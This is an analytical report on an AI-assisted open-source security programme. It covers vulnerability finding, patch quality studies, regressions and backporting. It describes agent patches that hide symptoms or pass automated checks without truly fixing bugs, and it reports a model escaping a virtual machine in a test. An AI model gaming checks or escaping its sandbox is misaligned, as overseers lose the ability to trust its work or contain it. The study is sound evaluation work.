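Trail of Bits wrote on 28 July that both bugs were "now patched in Rust 1.98", but that version was still in testing. Rust's developers released it on 20 August, so people using the standard release waited another 23 days for the fixes. *Rust 1.98.0* (Rust, 2026) covers only selected changes and mentions neither bug. It discusses an older problem involving memory that a program had already freed, which the developers had fixed in version 1.96.

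The October list of merged fixes includes the Rust compiler, which supports the firm's claim that maintainers accepted at least some of its findings. But it's hard to judge how many programs the soundness hole or the miscompilation could have affected without a description of each. Knowing which old issue led to each bug would also help. If the new bugs closely resemble the old ones, they are good evidence for variant analysis, but if they don't, the old issues may have served mostly to send many agents into different parts of the compiler.

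The empty-address bug also shows why the search has to continue. Version 1.98.0 fixed one miscompilation but contained another, which the developers fixed two weeks later. If maintainers label a bug like that P-critical, the pipeline can start a new search from it.

### Rules made from past CVEs

The engineers also had Codex, under /goal, turn each project's past CVEs into rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for patterns. Semgrep takes the structure of the code into account, so a rule can match the same mistake even when variable names differ. Each rule had to flag the vulnerable version of the code but not the patched version.

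Suppose an old CVE describes a program that unpacks archives without checking the file names, so a malicious archive can write files anywhere on the computer. A rule that flags every file write would catch the old bug, but it would fail the test because it would also flag the patched version, which still writes files. A rule that flags file names taken from an archive and used without a check would pass.

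This is a good success condition for an agent because a computer can verify it in seconds, without relying on the agent's opinion of its own work. However, a rule that matches only the exact line the developers changed would also pass, because it flags the old version and ignores the new one, but it won't find similar mistakes elsewhere. The engineers had met the same problem when they gave Codex an exact root cause. A further condition could partly fix this, such as requiring the rule to catch a rewritten copy of the vulnerable code.

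The rules produced 11 "variant hits" across several projects, few enough for engineers to check by hand. A hit is a place that matches a rule and may contain a bug, so there could be fewer than 11 vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits didn't publish how many rules there were or how many hits were real bugs.

The rules may be more useful than this first set of hits, because they are much easier to reuse than the conversation with an agent that found a bug. A project can run them on every proposed change at little cost, without a language model, and catch a developer about to repeat an old mistake.

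In its launch post, Trail of Bits described a similar pipeline for finding variants of past CVEs, which Codex built in a day. Trail of Bits wrote that this kind of analysis, with /goal and models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, found new bugs and that almost all of the output was worth reading, but gave no counts. The Semgrep rules may have come from that pipeline or a later version of it. The Rust search started instead from the maintainers' own priority label, so it could use bugs that had never received a CVE.

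### The Keycloak flaws

A search doesn't always need to start from a known bug. During what Trail of Bits calls a discovery run, /goal found two potential high-severity bugs in Keycloak, a server that handles logins for other applications. Both were in the part that uses SAML, a standard that lets one organisation's server confirm a user's identity to another's. For example, if a university lets staff from a partner company log in with their company accounts, the company's server sends the university's Keycloak server a signed message identifying the person, and Keycloak logs them in.

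The field report gives no further details, but two vulnerabilities published eight days later are very likely the two bugs it mentions. Both are in Keycloak's SAML code, and Red Hat, which handles Keycloak's CVEs, credits both to Paul Bottinelli of Trail of Bits. They are also the only SAML flaws among the 12 security fixes in Keycloak (2026), the release notes for version 26.7.1. Trail of Bits hasn't confirmed the match in the field report.

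One flaw in Keycloak allowed forged logins. An administrator can connect Keycloak to another organisation's server by importing a file that describes the server and contains the certificate for checking its signatures. The file may also label each key with its purpose. If that label was missing, Keycloak did not check signatures on login messages, even though it had the certificate. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-16443* (2026), an attacker who knew a user's identifier on the outside server could forge a message and enter that user's account. In the university example, the attacker would need the identifier of somebody at the partner company, but not their password.

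The other flaw concerned a setting that lets users link an outside account to their Keycloak account without being able to log in through it. An administrator might choose this for a service whose security they don't fully trust. Keycloak enforced the setting in ordinary logins, but not when the login began at the outside service. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-16442* (2026) explains that an attacker who controlled the outside account could get full access to the linked Keycloak account. If Alice had linked an old account with a weak password, for instance, anyone who broke into it could also get into her university account.

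Red Hat rated both flaws Important, with a severity of 7.4 out of 10. An attacker wouldn't need to log in or trick the user into doing anything, but Red Hat scored the attacks as difficult to carry out. The forged-login flaw depends on how the administrator set up the connection, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-16443* describes the necessary configurations as common, which makes that flaw more worrying.

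Bottinelli's report of the forged-login flaw reached Red Hat on 17 July, and Keycloak released fixes for both flaws on 5 August. Users had to upgrade, because Red Hat offered no other remedy. Expert Insights' *Keycloak Fixed 20 CVEs in Two Weeks, Four Allowing Account Takeover* (2026) found no reports of attacks using either flaw by 25 August. It also reports that Keycloak fixed 20 CVEs that month, and that the worst was another flaw, which affected password resets and had a severity of 9.1.

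The two Keycloak flaws are among the clearest successes in the field report. Both let an outsider into someone else's account, and Red Hat confirmed them and rated their severity close to what the engineers had expected. Like the NATS Server fixes, they are missing from the October list. They are less useful for learning how to write a good goal, because Trail of Bits didn't publish the one it used for Keycloak.

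### Where the engineers are still needed

Trail of Bits concludes that a run is "mostly decided before the model starts", because the agent will pursue whatever result the engineer defines. The firm thinks an expert still has to know where to look, check that a result is worth reporting, and understand what maintainers expect from a vulnerability report.

Models already do some of this work. Codex drafts the goals, picks the parts of zlib to attack and searches for duplicates, while other models reject weak candidates in the Rust pipeline. But the engineers still made the choices that shaped each search. For example, Valerio decided to start from P-critical issues, and engineers noticed that an exact root cause was too narrow a search target and that Codex wasn't reading all the code. An inexperienced user might have taken "no bugs found" to mean that the code was sound.

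An agent can write a finding to a folder, as the kubernetes-client goal required, but an engineer still has to decide who should see it. Bottinelli reported the forged-login flaw privately to Red Hat, 19 days before there was a fix.

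## How maintainers received the reports and fixes

Maintainers' actions are better evidence of what they thought of the reports than their compliments are. They can thank an engineer out of politeness, but they are unlikely to spend time fixing a bug they don't think is real. Trail of Bits also chose which compliments to publish.

### Who wrote the fixes

The aiohttp maintainers acted fastest. According to Trail of Bits' launch post, they wrote and merged all eight of their fixes within hours, seven of them in a single five-hour window. They could hardly have done this if the reports had been vague or if they had doubted that the bugs were real. The post doesn't give the time they received the reports, so "within hours" may refer to how long the coding took rather than how long the firm waited for a response.

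Go's maintainers asked for reports but no help with fixing the bugs, and they received no patches. The first-week list from Trail of Bits includes 18 Go issues, 17 of them numbered between 79851 and 79868, so the engineers must have filed them almost all at once. None of the 18 had led to a fix by 22 June. The list doesn't include a reason for the maintainers' request, but experienced developers may find it easier to write a fix than to check somebody else's, particularly in cryptographic code.

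At freenginx, the project's founder, Maxim Dounin, wrote fixes himself. Dounin (2026), in *[PATCH] HTTP/3*, fixed the HTTP/3 overflow by raising the space reserved for a length prefix from four bytes to eight. Four bytes are enough unless a block of data exceeds about a gigabyte, and even then freenginx might write only one byte too many. Dounin considered that unlikely in practice. He took a similar view of the stale pointer in the compression code, which freenginx's *[PATCH] Gzip* repairs by adding one line. freenginx's *[PATCH] Mail* fixes both mail bugs with one change to how the server handles a connection it is about to close.

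The engineers probably offered patches for all eight freenginx bugs. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence. The firm's freenginx issues are #21 to #28, and its three open pull requests, #31, #35 and #36, appear to fix #22, #26 and #27, so each is numbered nine higher than its issue. If the engineers submitted patches in the same order as the issues, #30, #32, #33, #34 and #37 were their patches for the five bugs that freenginx fixed in other ways, and the project closed those patches without merging them. The first-week list has only "merged" and "open" categories for pull requests, so it wouldn't show rejected ones.

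The programme worked much more as intended with RustCrypto and Python, where the engineers wrote patches and the maintainers merged them. RustCrypto merged 10 of the 14 pull requests on the list, and the teams behind python.org and Python's release tools merged seven of nine.

### What happened to the open submissions

The first-week list ends on 22 June. cURL's week with an engineer finished around 5 June, so if the other projects had a similar schedule, most of the open items had been pending for less than three weeks, which isn't long for a volunteer project.

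At least ten of the 27 open pull requests would each fix one of the 32 open issues: three at freenginx, three at go-jose and Let's Encrypt, two at NATS Server and two in Python's release tools. Go accounts for another 18 issues, leaving only four open issues without a matching open patch. The maintainers had already merged a fix for one of those four, a go-jose bug involving confusion over who signed a message.

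Some of the open pull requests may never have been meant to be merged in their original form. At pyca/cryptography, one of them (#14992) covers parameter and key handling for three cryptographic methods. Three later pull requests divide much of the same work into Diffie–Hellman, RSA and test data. The maintainers had merged the Diffie–Hellman part by 22 June. Somebody seems to have split a large change into pieces that were easier to review. If so, the original would eventually be closed unmerged, and anyone simply counting merged and unmerged pull requests would record a rejection even though the project had accepted part of the work.

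Trail of Bits hasn't published an item-by-item follow-up. Its October page covers only merged fixes, and its November tally includes 207 open patches but not their dates. Neither gives a reason for any rejection. Anyone can look up the remaining items on GitHub, but a list of rejected patches with the maintainers' reasons would be more useful to other projects thinking of applying.

### cURL's account of its week

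Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, sends a weekly email about the project. Ten days before OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that a Trail of Bits engineer had spent a week on cURL's code and listed 22 issues. The cURL team treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. The rest were unclear documentation, bugs to fix and a few false positives.

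Stenberg's response is some of the best outside evidence on whether the engineers' checks work, because Trail of Bits didn't select it. He wrote, without praise or complaint, that the list "gave us a little more to work on". Most of the list was useful, but some wrong reports got past the engineer.

cURL was a hard place to find anything new. The project was already receiving more than one vulnerability report a day, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, and basically all of the people behind the pending ones had used AI. Its developers also ran several AI scanners themselves, including Codex Security, which Patch the Planet offers to participants. When cURL published a record 18 vulnerabilities with its release of 24 June, six came from Aisle, the security company whose researcher also found most of October's cURL flaws, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week]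 June 26, 2026*. The one from Trail of Bits was probably among the other 12.

By October, cURL had merged 21 fixes credited to the programme. A few of the 22 entries in the June batch were wrong, so that batch probably doesn't account for all the fixes. Trail of Bits therefore seems to have kept finding bugs in cURL after the first week.

For comparison, Anthropic sent cURL a later automated report of 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, at the project's request. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed the other four.

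| | Trail of Bits, June | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22 issues of varying severity | 45 claimed vulnerabilities |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Dismissed | "a few" | 4 |

If "a few" means three, cURL dismissed about 14 percent of the Trail of Bits list and 9 percent of Anthropic's. On these small numbers, the engineer's review doesn't seem to have produced a cleaner list than the automated report. But Anthropic's report had the benefit of five more months of model development, and it was wrong about severity in most cases, since 40 of the 45 issues weren't vulnerabilities. You would expect a human reviewer to help most with severity. The engineer gave the 22 issues a range of severities, but we don't know how many of those ratings cURL agreed with.

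Stenberg's opinion of AI-assisted reports had changed a great deal by then. In May 2025 he wrote, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that cURL would ban anyone who submitted "AI slop" and had never received a valid security report made with AI's help. cURL later closed the bug bounty that paid people for reports. The reports then improved, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates what he calls "high quality chaos" to around March 2026. So by the time the engineers arrived in June, cURL's main difficulty had shifted from the number of bad reports to the number of good ones.

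### The statements on the programme page

Trail of Bits publishes nine statements from maintainers but doesn't name the maintainers or their projects, so outsiders can't compare the statements with a public tracker. All nine are favourable, which is unsurprising because the firm chose which statements to publish.

The most specific response came from a maintainer whose project had a security audit last year and has since received AI audits from "countless people". Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. The maintainer rated its reports above all others the project had received this year, because they explained each bug clearly, stated its impact accurately and included a correct reproducer (an input or program that triggers the bug). Another maintainer wrote that some of the bugs were old, and that several security audits and an extensive search with language models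 had missed them.

These results are impressive, but cURL's week produced one confirmed vulnerability, and nothing in the nine statements suggests that such weeks happen. A typical project could fall anywhere between these results and cURL's.

Four of the statements compare the programme's reports with the ones maintainers usually get, but they don't all describe the same problem with the usual reports. One maintainer contrasts the findings with "typical AI slop". Another writes that AI-generated reports are usually right about the bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model. Someone who knows the project still has to work out whether such a bug matters. The same maintainer found the programme's findings all correct and realistic about the threat, with patches that needed only minor tweaks.

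Some maintainers praised benefits other than bug finding. One valued the initial conversation, which let the project explain what earlier reviews had covered. Another liked that the work drew attention to design decisions from 10, 20 or 30 years ago that the project ought to document. An automated report is less likely to provide either benefit, so these are a better argument for paying engineers than the bug counts are.

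Trail of Bits wrote in its July field report that Rust's maintainers mistook Kevin Valerio's work for a team's. The firm presents this as a compliment, and the merged fixes suggest that the reports were good. But if one engineer can send as many reports as a team, the project may need several people to answer them.

### The risk of leaving a backlog

An engineer who finds bugs for a week and then moves on can leave maintainers with more work than they can finish. In two of the nine statements, maintainers hint at this. One now has "hundreds of actionable bug reports", and another expects getting through the findings to take a while. At the launch, Сизов (2026) raised a related doubt in *OpenAI хоче знаходити та виправляти помилки у відкритому коді*, a Ukrainian news report. He compared the engineers to emergency medics and found it unclear how the programme would work in the long term or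 at a larger scale.

If a project ends its week with 300 good reports and its maintainers can deal with ten a week, they will need 30 weeks to get through them. By then the engineer, who stays for one week, will have left, and the free ChatGPT Pro subscription, which lasts about 26 weeks, will have ended.

OpenAI answers that the engineers provide patches and tests, and also leave tools that a project can keep using, such as fuzzing harnesses and automated steps for sorting reports. If a ready-made patch halves the time each report takes, the 300 reports will need 15 weeks instead of 30. This is a good reply where patches exist, but on 5 November 1,376 of the programme's reports still needed one.

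Maintainers also have to review patches, and time for review may be the scarcer resource. In early June, Stenberg apologised to cURL's mailing list for not merging more of the pending pull requests, because security reports had taken up his time. A patch from Trail of Bits joins the same queue. It saves a maintainer from writing the fix but still needs review, so whether it saves time overall depends on how good the patch is.

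The strongest defence of the programme is that the bugs were there anyway. Stenberg argues that if cURL hadn't asked for the Anthropic batch, other people with AI tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. A project can't avoid that work by declining to look, though doing so may mean that reports come one at a time from strangers instead of in one organised batch with patches, and an attacker might find some of the bugs first.

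This argument is strongest if the supply of old bugs is running out, because then hard work now means less work later. Stenberg is convinced that the flood of reports will end, but can't tell whether that will take six months or four years. He suggests watching the median age of newly reported vulnerabilities. The median stays high while people are still finding old bugs, and once they have found most of them, new reports should mainly concern recent code. In late June cURL's median was still over six years, and one of the 18 vulnerabilities in that month's release dated from March 2001.

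### Advice for maintainers

The programme can't send an engineer to every project, so Trail of Bits also advises maintainers overwhelmed by AI-generated reports to remove duplicates, filter out false positives and correct severity ratings.

The firm thinks automatically removing duplicate reports gets rid of most of the noise. If three people report the same crash under different titles, the maintainer then needs to read only one report.

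False positives are harder because a general tool can't account for what a particular project promises its users. Trail of Bits admits that its own general tool, fp-check, helps only to a point. It therefore wants every project to publish a THREAT_MODEL.md file like the ones the firm's engineers use.

A project can publish its own severity criteria. "Critical" might mean that a stranger can run code on a computer with the default settings, while "low" might mean that an attack needs an unusual setup and does little harm. An AGENTS.md file can then point agents to both documents.

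The firm bases this advice on its experience with pyca/cryptography's security documentation. The maintainer's complaint about reports that misjudge the security model also supports it, since a published threat model should prevent that mistake. A maintainer could write a first version in an afternoon, and the same files would help both reporters' agents and the project's own sorting tool.

A reporter can still ignore the files, and the advice helps much less when a project is overwhelmed by correct reports. Filtering would not have removed the 18 vulnerabilities that cURL published in June, because they were all real. cURL instead changed when and how it accepts reports. A post in Stenberg's *Category Archives* announced a "summer of bliss", in which the project would not handle vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. Any new cURL vulnerability that the engineers found in July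 would have had to wait.

The project made a more lasting change on 26 October. According to a later post in Stenberg's *Category Archives*, it has since insisted that people file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues instead of reporting them privately. All 13 vulnerabilities that cURL had pending on 5 June were low or medium severity, so all of them would have been filed publicly under the new rule.

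## Whether AI-assisted fixes hold up

A merged patch can still be wrong. It might stop the attack in the bug report but miss another route to the same bug, or break something that used to work. Merge counts don't show how often this happens, so someone has to test the patches.

### The 1Password study

On 6 August 2026, 1Password, a company that makes a password manager, published a test of AI-written patches titled *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. Two models produced a clean fix in 26.0 percent of attempts. A clean fix removes the vulnerability without adding a new one or changing the program's intended behavior. The researchers had expected more than 67 percent.

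The researchers gave GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six vulnerabilities to fix, including one in Linux, one in Chrome and one in the Exim mail server. Each needed changes in several parts of the code, and all were so recent that the models had probably not seen the real fixes in training. Choosing recent vulnerabilities was a sensible precaution, since *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another benchmark in which about one in four of the agents' fixes was a memorised patch.

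For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote nine prompts, some accurate and some misleading, and set up three working environments. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination, which comes to 540 per vulnerability and 6,480 for both models together. The researchers dropped 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix. The other 6,080 had these results:

| Result | Share of patches |
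|---|---|
| Clean fix | 26.0% |
| Secure fix that wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability still there, a new one added, or both | 53.9% |

A patch in the second row might, for example, reject valid files along with the malicious ones.

The share of clean fixes rose only to 31 percent when the agent was given accurate guidance about the bug and its fix, and fell to 15 percent when the guidance was wrong. An engineer who misdiagnoses a bug and passes the mistake on to the agent could therefore halve its chance of fixing the bug properly.

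More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, passed user input to a component that evaluates expressions, so an attacker could send an expression that ran commands. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the input, but an attacker may find a harmful expression that doesn't use those characters. A better fix replaces the component with a restricted one.

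### Who graded the patches

The two models also graded both their own patches and each other's, and the headline figure averages the two sets of scores.

Two critics cite the paper's comparison of these scores with human judgements, flyingpenguin in the polemical blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) and Trail of Bits in a reply published on 15 September. The models and the human reviewers sorted patches into five categories and chose the same one in 65.9 percent of the reviewed cases. They agreed more often on whether a patch fixed the original bug (87.7 percent) than on whether it added a new one (70.5 percent). The two models disagreed with each other on 36.8 percent of the patches.

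Such unreliable grades make the 26 percent figure uncertain, but not necessarily too low. Two of the graders' mistakes made the models look better than they were. For the Linux vulnerability, the graders treated the developers' first fix as correct, although it contained an off-by-one error (a count or position that is wrong by one). The models repeated the error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24 of them. The graders also accepted many Chrome patches that moved the flaw to another part of the code.

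If the graders counted the other 224 Linux patches as clean, the true overall rate would be about 22 percent. Trail of Bits also found that 8 percent of the grades for ActiveMQ, a messaging server, wrongly penalised the models for a change that the fix was supposed to make. Correcting all of those grades in the models' favour would add only a little over one percentage point.

flyingpenguin calls the study disinformation, mainly because the authors knew about the Linux and Chrome errors and kept the headline. That is a fair complaint about the headline, but "disinformation" goes too far. The authors described the errors in their own paper, and 1Password released all the patches so that others could check them.

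### Trail of Bits' reply

Trail of Bits has a stake in this argument because OpenAI, which makes one of the two models, funds Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper criticises one of the programme's patches. Trail of Bits' objections vary in strength.

Two of the nine prompts, which supplied 22 percent of the data, told the agent to apply the wrong fix. Leaving them out would change little. If they produced clean fixes 15 percent of the time, excluding them would raise the overall rate from 26 percent to about 29 percent.

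Two other conditions may have mattered more. In one of the three environments, which supplied 36 percent of the data, the agents couldn't compile or run the code, and few programmers would submit a security patch without running it. The researchers also told agents that had a sample exploit to stop once their patch blocked it, but then graded the patch on other routes to the bug as well. An agent with different instructions might have found some of those routes. In the current version of its post, revised in October, 1Password acknowledges that its constraints may have limited the agents and proposes to study whether stronger checks change the result.

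The 26 percent average also comes from only six bugs. The share of clean fixes ranged from 3 percent for one bug to 60 percent for another, and Trail of Bits calculates a standard error of about nine percentage points for the mean. Allowing two standard errors either way, the rate for similar bugs could be anywhere from 8 to 44 percent. Running thousands more attempts on the same six bugs wouldn't narrow that range much. 1Password chose the bugs for their complex fixes, so 26 percent isn't an estimate of the rate for ordinary bugs.

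Trail of Bits also gives a much higher figure for trials in which agents could run code and weren't told to apply a wrong fix. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86 percent, blocked the sample exploit. The firm acknowledges that blocking one exploit doesn't prove a complete repair. In the benchmark that Vaughan describes, this kind of test inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. If the same factor applied here, the real rate would be about 47 percent. Trail of Bits doesn't give the share of clean fixes among these patches, which would have answered 1Password's headline most directly.

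Neither figure covers the newest models. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* noted that the study left out models with stronger security skills, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the programme has since used.

### How often human developers get it wrong

The 1Password study has no proper human comparison, so Trail of Bits supplied one from its consulting work. When the firm audits software, the client's developers fix the reported vulnerabilities and the firm checks their fixes. It looked at the first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities from 236 audits between 2024 and 2026 and found that 283 (12.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.5 to 14.5 percent) did not fully resolve the issue.

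This is useful, but it has some of the faults that the firm finds in 1Password's figure:

| | 1Password's AI patches | Trail of Bits' human fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Six vulnerabilities with complex fixes | 2,265 vulnerabilities from client audits |
| What counts as success | No vulnerability left or added, and no wrong change in behaviour | The reported issue is fully resolved |
| Who judged | The two models that wrote the patches | Trail of Bits engineers |
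| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, 1Password released the patches and software | The post gives only totals |

A fix that removes the vulnerability but breaks an unrelated feature could count as a success under the standard used for human fixes, while 1Password would put it in the second row of its results. The human figure may also be too low, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake after an informal conversation, before the formal check. Comparing 12.5 percent with 1Password's 74 percent would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between people and models. A fair comparison would test people and models on the same bugs, with the same tools and graders, and neither company has done that.

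### What maintainers did with the programme's patches

Trail of Bits also published data on Patch the Planet. By 14 September, maintainers had merged or closed 186 of its public pull requests, and another 54 were open. Agents wrote these patches, and engineers directed the work and checked the results. The outcomes were:

| Outcome | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Merged with no security-related revision | 91 |
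| Merged after a security-related revision | 33 |
| Merged, but the record was unclear | 2 |
| Closed because other work replaced it or it went in elsewhere | 36 |
| Closed for reasons of policy, process, scope or maintenance | 14 |
| Rejected on technical grounds | 4 |
| Closed as a duplicate, or for other or unclear reasons | 6 |

The firm emphasises that maintainers accepted the original security fix in 91 of the 126 merged pull requests, or 72 percent. Those 91 are 49 percent of all 186 pull requests, a total that includes patches maintainers turned down.

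In about a quarter of the merged pull requests, the security fix was corrected or extended to cover more cases during the maintainers' review, even though an engineer had already checked it. A project that merged these patches without looking closely would probably have ended up with weaker fixes.

Maintainers rejected only four patches on technical grounds, but some of the 36 that other work replaced may also have been bad. A maintainer who sees a flaw in a patch may write a new one instead of rejecting it.

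### The freenginx crash

One of the closed pull requests (#35) was for freenginx, the web server whose overflows and stale pointers appeared on the first-week list. It concerned a memory bug in the part of the server that runs Perl code.

A Perl program can give freenginx a callback, a piece of code to run later. The original bug allowed Perl to destroy the callback before freenginx had used it. The programme's patch kept the callback alive, but it covered only two of the three places where the bug could occur. It also introduced a new crash:

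1. A request arrives, and freenginx stores a callback for it.
2. The request times out before freenginx runs the callback.
3. freenginx marks the request as unusable and then releases the callback.
4. Releasing the callback can run Perl code that still tries to use the request, and the process handling it crashes.

The maintainer closed the pull request and wrote a separate fix, which covered all three places but introduced the same crash. The 1Password paper documents both mistakes, and Trail of Bits agrees with the criticism of its patch.

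Two fixes are too few to compare people with agents, but they show why this kind of mistake is hard to catch. The agent's patch and the maintainer's both covered the point where freenginx uses the callback, but not what happens when a request ends early. Replaying the original attack or comparing the two patches wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Regressions after merging

In its September reply, Trail of Bits also looked for bugs that its merged patches had caused. It examined about 33,500 later commits in the participating projects and investigated those that changed the same files as the patches. It found at least 15 regressions and no exploitable vulnerabilities.

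By 21 October, Trail of Bits had reviewed all of the more than 130 pull requests that its engineers had written and maintainers had merged. It confirmed 21 regressions: 16 broke a function of the software, four affected building or testing, and one affected performance. If each regression was in a different pull request, about one in six pull requests had one.

The true number may be higher. Agents proposed 58 possible regressions in one run, and 21 proved real. The firm found that different runs produce different candidates, so another run might have found more. Some bugs also take months to show up, and most of these patches were less than five months old.

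Trail of Bits writes that none of the 21 broke a security protection. That seems to depend on a narrow definition, because two of the examples in its September post involve security checks:

- The fix for go-jose's missing-header crash (#240) exposed an existing gap, so the library could accept an encrypted message whose key had the wrong length for its stated method. A later change added the missing check.
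- noble-curves, a cryptographic library, supports a scheme called FROST, in which several people produce one signature together. A patch (#250) made it return a saved result when someone repeated a step, without first checking that the messages were the same as before. The maintainer corrected this.

According to the firm's review, neither was exploitable, but both show that a patch for one bug can weaken a check elsewhere, which is especially worrying in cryptographic code.

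### Patches that no engineer checked

Two outside studies give some idea of what AI-written patches are like before an engineer checks them. Both used older models than the programme does now.

For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the final of a US government competition in AI security. Each agent received the code, an input that caused the crash and the crash log, and had up to three attempts at a patch. After every attempt, an automatic check compiled the patched program, ran the project's tests and replayed the input. The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

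The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes, or 71 percent, and the weakest about 36. But between 20 and 40 percent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The reviewers found 145 of these, some with more than one fault. The most common faults were:

- A change to normal behaviour (55 cases). For example, an agent added a correct check but made the function stop too early and skip later work.
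- Hiding the symptom (38 cases). An agent might enlarge a buffer instead of correcting the miscalculation that overflowed it.
- A check that was too weak (28 cases), such as a size limit that still allowed enormous values.

An engineer who only runs the tests would miss all of these. Patch the Planet's review is worthwhile only if the engineers read the patch and look for other ways to reach the bug. They can still miss something, as happened with freenginx.

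Team Atlanta also found that asking a model to choose the best of several agents' patches generally worked better than relying on one agent, and that three candidates were enough.

The test was easier than the programme's work in some ways, because competition organisers had created the vulnerabilities and the agents already had an input that triggered each one. But the agents also had no threat model and no engineer to correct them, which made their task harder. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between the agents may be due to chance.

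METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the other study in March 2026. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests meant to fix ordinary bugs, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, even though all of them had already been merged. METR used this rate as a baseline to adjust for variation in maintainers' decisions, and estimated that maintainers would still refuse roughly half of the AI patches that had passed automated tests. Some of the AI patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others were just badly written.

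The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. Patch the Planet's engineers can do that, and 33 of the programme's merged fixes went through a security-related revision. The programme's merge rate of 67.7 percent isn't comparable with METR's 68 percent for human patches, because the projects had already accepted all of METR's human patches once. The programme's patches were new, and maintainers chose their own version over some of them.

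### The two plug-ins

After counting its regressions, Trail of Bits concluded that its engineers needed standard ways to write patches and to check them. On 21 October it released a plug-in for each, patching-bugs and regression-hunt. Both require a proof of concept that runs against a working copy of the software, through the interfaces a real user would use. If an agent can't produce one, the result is inconclusive.

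patching-bugs starts by reproducing the reported bug, then writes a fix and tests it in three steps:

1. Run the reproduction on the original code, which must fail.
2. Run it on the patched code, which must pass.
3. Remove the patch and run it again, which must fail as before.

The third step catches patches that only appear to work. For example, an agent working on a crash might install a newer version of another library that happens to stop the crash. The first two steps would make the patch look effective. But if the program still works after the agent removes the patch, something else must have fixed the crash.

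These steps use the same reproduction each time, so a patch that blocks only one route to the bug could pass all three. The plug-in therefore tells the agent to restore the security rule that the bug violated, such as "no request can write outside its own memory", instead of just stopping the reported attack. It also requires the agent to run regression-hunt, which works as follows:

1. An agent follows the changed code to the features that depend on it and lists what might have broken.
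2. It tries to reproduce each suspected regression on a running copy of the software.
3. A second agent, which hasn't seen the earlier work, repeats the demonstration.
4. Another agent decides whether the evidence is good enough. It must rule out other explanations, such as a bug that existed before the patch.

A project can guide both plug-ins with its threat model and a file of patching guidelines, which might specify how large a fix should be and what its tests must show.

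Trail of Bits used the 21 known regressions to compare the regression-hunt plug-in with Codex given a simple request to review the pull request for regressions. The plug-in produced 25 percent fewer false positives, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 38 percent. But its strict rules also caused it to label some of the known regressions "borderline". The firm hasn't said how many, which matters because a tool can reduce false positives simply by reporting less.

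The test may also overstate how well the plug-in works, because the firm designed the plug-in using its review of the same merged patches. A fairer test would use regressions from other projects. Trail of Bits is building an evaluation for patching-bugs, but there are no results yet. An earlier tool from September, post-patch-validation, instructs agents to test at least one other route to the bug, such as the cleanup code, which is the check the freenginx patch needed.

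### Why a public fix can help attackers

All this checking takes time, and delay becomes riskier once a fix is public, because anyone can compare the code before and after the change, work out what the bug was and attack people who haven't updated. When Anthropic tested how well a model could do this, Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself from 18 recent Firefox security patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

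An open pull request can be riskier than a merged one, because it describes the bug before any user has the fix. The go-jose patch for forged signatures was an open pull request on 22 June. Coordinated disclosure avoids this problem for dangerous bugs, and it kept the PHP flaw secret until October.

Even releasing a fix doesn't protect everyone, because most people run older versions of their software. Trail of Bits cites an estimate that about 95 percent of Ubuntu installations use a long-term release, which changes slowly and should still receive security fixes. Somebody has to adapt each fix to the older code. This work, called backporting, is tedious, and volunteers often don't get round to it. On 18 September, Linux 5.10, the oldest supported branch the firm counted, lacked fixes for 2,006 CVEs that developers had fixed in newer branches, though many of these may not be exploitable.

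In a post of 2 November, Trail of Bits describes using Codex for this work:

1. Codex compares versions and finds fixes that an older one lacks.
2. It adapts each patch where the surrounding code is different.
3. It runs tests and collects evidence that the fix works.
4. An engineer reviews the result and sends it to the maintainers.

The firm began with fixes that already fitted the older code and only had to be requested, then moved on to fixes that needed simple adaptation. By 29 October, the project had helped to get fixes for 149 CVEs into stable versions of Linux. This benefits users, but the total doesn't measure how well Codex adapts patches, because some of the fixes needed no adaptation. The post doesn't include the number of backports that caused regressions.

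Trail of Bits estimates that an engineer spends about 30 minutes on a simple backport and three hours on a harder one, not counting the initial setup, regression testing or the maintainers' time. Backporting the 2,006 missing fixes would take one person about 25 working weeks if they were all simple and almost three years if they were all harder ones.

In an experiment that the firm described in August, an engineer asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine on a computer running Debian 12, an older Linux release. In one of its three escapes, the model combined two bugs in libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access. The library's developers had already fixed both, but Debian 12 still shipped a vulnerable version. One of the bugs had no CVE, so a team that looked for missing fixes only by CVE number would have overlooked it.
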